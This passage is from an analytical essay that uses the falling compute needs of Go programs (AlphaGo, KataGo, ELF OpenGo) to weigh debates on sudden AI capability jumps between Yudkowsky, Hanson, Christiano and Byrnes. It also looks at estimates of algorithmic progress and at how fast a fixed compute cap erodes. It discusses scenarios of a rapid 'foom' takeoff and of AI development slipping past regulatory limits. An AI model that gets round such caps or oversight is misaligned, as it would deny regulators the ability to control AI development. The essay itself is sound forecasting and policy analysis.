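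Heninger checked several hundred graphs, from 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies, and found no good example of an overhang. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engines kept improving for military aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. Progress then stopped again, before speeds had quite returned to the earlier trend.

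On a graph, optical cables look even more like an overhang, with steady growth, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. Growth paused because moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth required three technical changes at once, while most earlier transitions had required one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods as designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. Heninger excludes both cases because he is interested in the effects of policy. But both resemble overhangs in which the hardware exists before the method that uses it, so his negative result applies to overhangs after a ban and is weaker evidence about the kinds found in Go.

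He suggests several reasons why bans don't usually lead to rapid catching up. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that they expect to remain restricted, and the workers are especially slow to return. The input may also improve more slowly after losing one of its main buyers. AI is a major market for GPUs, so a ban on AI development would probably slow progress in chips.

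A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that other technologies may be a poor guide to AI. Most are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a ban. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on chips improving at nearly the same rate without AI companies buying them.

Go programs account for almost none of the demand for GPUs, just as cars built for the land speed record account for almost none of the demand for jet engines. Nvidia would have developed the V100 even if no one had used it for Go, so computing power could accumulate whatever happened to Go research. Large AI systems, however, are now among the main reasons companies build faster chips, so a surplus that depends on those chips is less likely to keep growing if work on the systems stops.

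## Does Go support the case for a sudden jump?

Some researchers expect AI to pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or less. The fall in the compute needed for Go looks like evidence for them. The argument has five premises:

1. The first system to reach a capability uses much more compute than it needs.
2. Within a few years, researchers find ways to reach the same capability with far less.
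3. These savings come from better methods, so they work on existing hardware.
4. Anyone who applies the savings while keeping the old compute budget gets a much more capable system.
5. General AI, a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, will follow the same course.

If all five are true, whoever builds the first general AI could soon build a far more capable one without waiting for new chips. In Go, the compute needed for training did fall greatly within two years, on existing chips. But the first superhuman program may not have been wasteful to train, and nobody quickly used the more efficient methods to achieve much stronger play.

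### Was the first program wasteful?

AlphaGo Lee certainly used more compute to play than it needed. By the earlier estimate, AlphaGo Zero's network could have matched it with about one 6,000th of the compute.

It is less clear that AlphaGo Lee's training was wasteful. AlphaGo Zero needed about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to overtake it, seven times as much as KataGo's entire 2019 run, but AlphaGo Lee itself may have used less compute than KataGo. If the 40,000 hours of training that Jang reports were on K80 processors, they amount to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, a fifth of KataGo's total. That figure is probably too low, and KataGo ended up stronger, so AlphaGo Lee's training may still have been wasteful.

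Supporters of the argument could reply that AlphaGo Zero is the better guide to an AI that has to go beyond what people know, because AlphaGo Lee had human games to copy. That is reasonable for a future system that learns from scratch, but today's language models learn from human writing first and then practise on problems, which is closer to how AlphaGo Lee learned.

### Quick savings on existing chips

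KataGo's 50-fold saving in compute over ELF OpenGo did not come from newer chips, since both programs trained on V100s. The saving over AlphaGo Zero was smaller, at 7-fold to 15-fold, or 3-fold to 6-fold without the Go-specific techniques. But even these savings are large compared with hardware progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a growth rate of about 30% a year for computing power per dollar. At that rate, cheaper chips would take about four years to match a 3-fold saving and about ten years to match a 15-fold one.

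Finding the savings also took little effort, since Wu did it largely by himself with a few dozen GPUs. He could learn from earlier open projects, but the developers of the first general AI could learn from their own records and would probably have many more people working on the problem.

### The leap and the savings came two years apart

The large gain in strength came in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used more training compute than any earlier Go program. In 2019, KataGo greatly reduced the compute needed for training, while reaching a strength that other programs already had. The jump the argument describes would require someone to adopt the more efficient method and still use as much compute as earlier programs had, which no one did with KataGo's methods in 2019.

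The fall in playing compute fits the case for a sudden jump better, because the programs of 2017 were far stronger than AlphaGo Lee and ran on far fewer chips. But part of that improvement came from heavier training, so a developer without a large training budget could not have achieved all of it.

One objection is that nobody with thousands of GPUs still cared about Go in 2019, whereas every large AI company would want a better general AI. AlphaGo Zero shows how fast a program can improve when a laboratory does care. DeepMind kept training the program after it matched AlphaGo Lee, and it gained 760 Elo points in the next 36 hours, so it spent very little time near the level of the best humans.

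A 50-fold saving in compute might add about 400 to 1,300 Elo points in Go, but the tests of chess engines showed that the gain depends heavily on how much a program already searches. Nobody knows how much the first general AI would gain from the same saving.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing about sudden jumps since 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve so quickly that it would outpace the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on much accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies.

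In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. He argued that the program had become stronger without using centuries of human Go knowledge, and that one laboratory had built it from a simple design without relying on an industry of suppliers. He also noted that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI improving its own design. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn from self-play.

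Yudkowsky's post begins with AlphaGo Zero's four TPUs and three days of training. AlphaGo Zero used those four chips to play matches, and it learned that quickly partly because DeepMind used about 1,600 chips in training. Hardware can't explain its win over AlphaGo Lee, though, since it played with a twelfth as many chips.

The same question is harder to settle in chess. In a comment on a copy of Yudkowsky's post, gjm estimated that AlphaZero's chips had about 5,000 times the processing power of the ones running Stockfish, which AlphaZero beat in 2017. He guessed that each doubling would add 20 rating points at that level, so the same amount of hardware might have made Stockfish about 240 points stronger, enough to account for AlphaZero's winning margin. Hippke later measured a gain of about 24 points per doubling for deep searches, which suggests that the guess was sensible.

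DeepMind's lead was also short. Yudkowsky suggested that others might be unable to copy AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. Seven months after the paper, Facebook released a program that had trained on ordinary GPUs and beaten top professionals. A lead that short may still matter if the system is general. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared AlphaGo Zero with OpenAI's GPT-3 and judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else.

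Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool, like methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, which also outperform people at particular tasks. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, so finding another tool is little evidence that one project could overtake the world economy.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists evidence that could change Hanson's view of intelligence, including big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. The gains in playing strength in 2017 were lumpy, with two changes to the network adding about 600 Elo points each. KataGo's reductions in training compute were much less lumpy, because they came from many changes that each cut it by a factor of two or less. Neither result refutes Hanson's main point, because a game with fixed rules can't show how many tools a general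 system would need.

### Christiano and the arrival of a large laboratory

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for gradual change in a 2018 essay on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, though Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

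His main reason is that a slightly worse AI should come before an extremely powerful one, because it would already be profitable enough that someone would build it. Yudkowsky answers that having most of the ideas does not give you most of the result. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, which produces very little just below the critical point but has a rapidly growing chain reaction just above it. He says AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go.

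When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Go in September 2021, Christiano said that Yudkowsky overestimated how sharply progress had broken from the earlier trend. He said such a leap happens when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had written the best programs, and even then it takes a few years. He expected so much investment in general AI that no newcomer could leap ahead like this. Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right projects. Companies were spending billions on software in 2015, but hardly any of it went to projects like AlphaGo.

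Christiano suggested measuring progress in Go by how fast Elo ratings rise. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months between the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and 1,119 points in the next ten months, a rate of 110 to 120 points a month in both periods. The ratings may exaggerate the gaps between related programs, but they show no sudden jump after the project became public, which fits Christiano's account. Still, AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating Lee Sedol in five months, and steady progress at that speed leaves little more time to prepare than a jump would.

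He also proposed tracking how fast the compute needed for a task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important, and he wondered what it would show for Go in the AlphaGo years. It would have shown no clear fall in training compute in 2016 or 2017, when playing strength made the enormous leap they were arguing about.

Yudkowsky and Christiano can each also cite KataGo as support. Yudkowsky can point out that one person found a large gain that a major company had missed. Christiano can answer that Facebook was reproducing someone else's method and that few people were trying to reduce the compute that self-play needs, so easy gains remained. He says that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them.

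That November, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a similar case, EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from far less play than its predecessors. Yudkowsky said the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into the problem. But EfficientZero is weaker evidence about overhang than KataGo, because learning from less play doesn't necessarily take less compute.

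### Byrnes and a new kind of AI

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that the first general AI might need surprisingly little compute. He expects it to come from a learning method not yet discovered, closer to the human brain's, rather than from language models. He thinks this method would reach human-level AI with about a thousandth of the compute that went into the largest language models of 2022. That would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly less than AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. He thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of further research.

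One of his reasons, drawn from AlphaZero, is that a method that takes a program from scratch to human level should take it further with little extra research. Go supports this part of the argument. KataGo went from strong professional to superhuman in less than six days using the same method, although its total compute grew 13-fold. The research effort between AlphaGo Fan's match and AlphaGo Master's online games is also consistent with the argument. The AlphaGo Zero paper has 17 authors, and if all of them had worked full-time over that period, the total would have been about 21 person-years.

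However, a Go program can play millions of games in a few days, and the rules determine who won each one. A general AI would have to learn many tasks that have no fast simulator or clear score.

Hardware suitable for AlphaGo Zero's method was on sale about five years before the method was complete. This makes Go a partial counterexample to the common objection that if a method powerful enough to cause a sudden jump existed, someone would already have found it. But earlier versions of AlphaGo had used parts of the method, so people who followed the field had some warning.

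Byrnes returned to the question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which asks whether researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after a method first works, or need thousands of person-years to find gains that add up to several orders of magnitude. He favours the first view, which would mean that it takes little work to turn a system that barely works into one that works very well. Go is consistent with that so far. No one since KataGo has published a comparable reduction in the compute needed to learn Go from scratch, but few people have tried.

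### How fast compute requirements fall today

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls about tenfold each year. His 80% range is 2-fold to 50-fold. He reviewed two estimates from papers of his own, one by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and one by Aaron Scher:

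| Estimate | Central figure, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Scher, estimates how quickly the compute needed to repeat a result falls after someone first achieves it. KataGo likewise repeated an earlier result with less compute. Scher's headline figure is 60-fold a year, but the median of his trend lines is 16-fold, and his overall guess is 20-fold.

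Ho has serious doubts about all these numbers. Companies often don't publish their training compute, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. His 2024 estimate assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption alone, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the estimate. Models can also do well on benchmarks without being equally good at real work.

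Comparing two individual systems can give absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Over a full year, a fivefold fall every month would multiply to about 240 million. The same thing happens in Go:

| Earlier run | KataGo's saving | Months between them | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, up to AlphaGo Lee's level | 7-fold | 20 | 3-fold |
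| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 15-fold | 20 | 5-fold |
| ELF OpenGo, retrained version | 50-fold | 4 | 125,000-fold |

The last figure is meaningless as a rate of progress, because ELF OpenGo was not the most efficient program of its time. The figures for AlphaGo Zero are more sensible and fall in the same range as the lower estimates for language models.

Some of the fall in the compute needed for language models comes from training them to copy other models. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. As with AutoGo, counting only the student's compute makes the saving look larger than it is. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues more broadly that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data. Ho largely agrees, though he is not sure data can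 explain such fast progress.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's recent program nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 for the original. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving into roughly 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from running them more efficiently and 8-fold from better data. Without the hardware gains, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or slightly less than 2-fold a year. Without the data gains as well, it is about 1.4-fold a year.

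In Go, better data and better algorithms are hard to separate because the program produces its own data. For example, KataGo varies the length of its searches, a change to the algorithm that makes the training games more useful.

### Do the best ideas need large experiments?

Progress could continue, or even speed up, without more hardware if researchers can find and test the most valuable ideas on small systems. If this work needs enormous training runs, the supply of chips limits how sudden a jump could be.

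In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small language models and could account for less than a factor of 10. KataGo's ablations also left a gap, but a much smaller one, with six techniques explaining a factor of about 9 out of the 50-fold reduction in compute.

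They attribute most of the missing gain to innovations that help more as training gets larger. The main one is the transformer, which replaced an older type of language network, the LSTM. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM with 10^15 FLOP of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the gain is over 20,000-fold. Ho points out that this extrapolates five powers of ten beyond the experiments, so the exact figure is doubtful.

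MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that what looks like a stream of new ideas may largely be the effect of larger training runs. If everyone had switched to transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing else, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs would still have kept growing because companies trained larger models.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reaches a similar view. Josephson's team tested several improvements on a small version of GPT-2. Three that work at any model size together made training 3.5 times as efficient. The transformer and related ideas can cut the compute needed 10-fold to 50-fold or more, but mainly in large models, and some such ideas hurt small ones. He therefore expects a shortage of compute to slow the discovery of the most important methods.

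Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now approach the size of the largest training runs. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of top-end GPUs, far more than most outsiders can afford.

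The transformer's history supports Davidson's view. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. That is a 45th of the compute KataGo used. The transformer's full value appeared only in much larger models, but its inventors could see that it was worth pursuing without training one.

KataGo's record is also some evidence that small experiments can identify useful techniques. Wu's two-day tests showed that each technique helped, though they probably understated how much. But his full run was only about ten times as long. For a company training one of the largest language models, an experiment a tenth as long as the full run would itself be a huge project.

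These findings can support either side of the argument about jumps. If good ideas need ever larger training runs to show their benefits, AI systems that automate research may soon run short of compute. But if someone finds such an idea using little compute when huge data centres already exist, the first full-sized run could produce a large jump in capability. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise concludes that such methods could count for or against a rapid, software-driven acceleration, depending on one's other assumptions.

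Ho thinks the compute bottleneck makes this kind of acceleration less likely, without ruling it out. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell on another possible limit. Even with millions of automated researchers, progress could depend on how well they divide their work and combine the results. There is some evidence that AI already helps with this work. On OpenAI's Codex project, the share of working days on which contributors added very high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026.

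### What a limit on compute buys

Governments could cap the compute a developer may use, or require developers to report training runs above a certain size. A fixed cap allows more capable systems each year, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. A cap of 10^22 FLOP would have stopped AlphaGo Zero just before it reached AlphaGo Lee's level in 2017. By 2019, KataGo could have reached a higher level with less than a fifth of that compute.

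If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a system that now needs k times the cap will fit under it after log k / log r years. For a system that needs 100 times the cap:

| Fall in compute needed, per year | Years until the system fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 1.2 |

Regulators could lower the cap every year to compensate, but the cap would then begin to affect ordinary users. To prevent anyone from reaching ELF OpenGo's strength, a cap that started just below 2,000 GPUs for two weeks would have had to fall below 28 GPUs for 19 days.

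A cap on computation might also slow the research that makes the cap less effective. Barnett tested this with 36 innovations used in training two leading open language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the computation behind the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware. About half would still have been allowed under either a cap on total computation at the amount used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia GPUs that many laboratories used in 2023 and 2024. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Some of these nine still had to run on a lot of hardware at once.

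Wu could have trained KataGo under either limit, or very nearly. His 28 V100s were rated at a combined 3,500 trillion operations per second, less than half the rating of eight H100s. KataGo's 2019 run took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-2 trained for a week on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, which could have performed at most about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in that time.

Barnett's figures have errors in both directions. They leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the innovations took more compute than he counted. But researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully.

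The experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level could slow research considerably, even though it would be 10 to 100 times below what the largest training runs used in 2025.

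If the most valuable methods help mainly in large training runs, a low cap would stay effective for longer than these rates suggest. A developer limited to 10^15 FLOP would have gained 6.3-fold from switching to a transformer, while one allowed 30 times as much would have gained 26-fold. Estimates based on the largest models may therefore exaggerate how quickly small developers can catch up.

Byrnes's scenario would be much harder to control. If human-level AI needs only 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a compute cap low enough to prevent it would also have prohibited AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.
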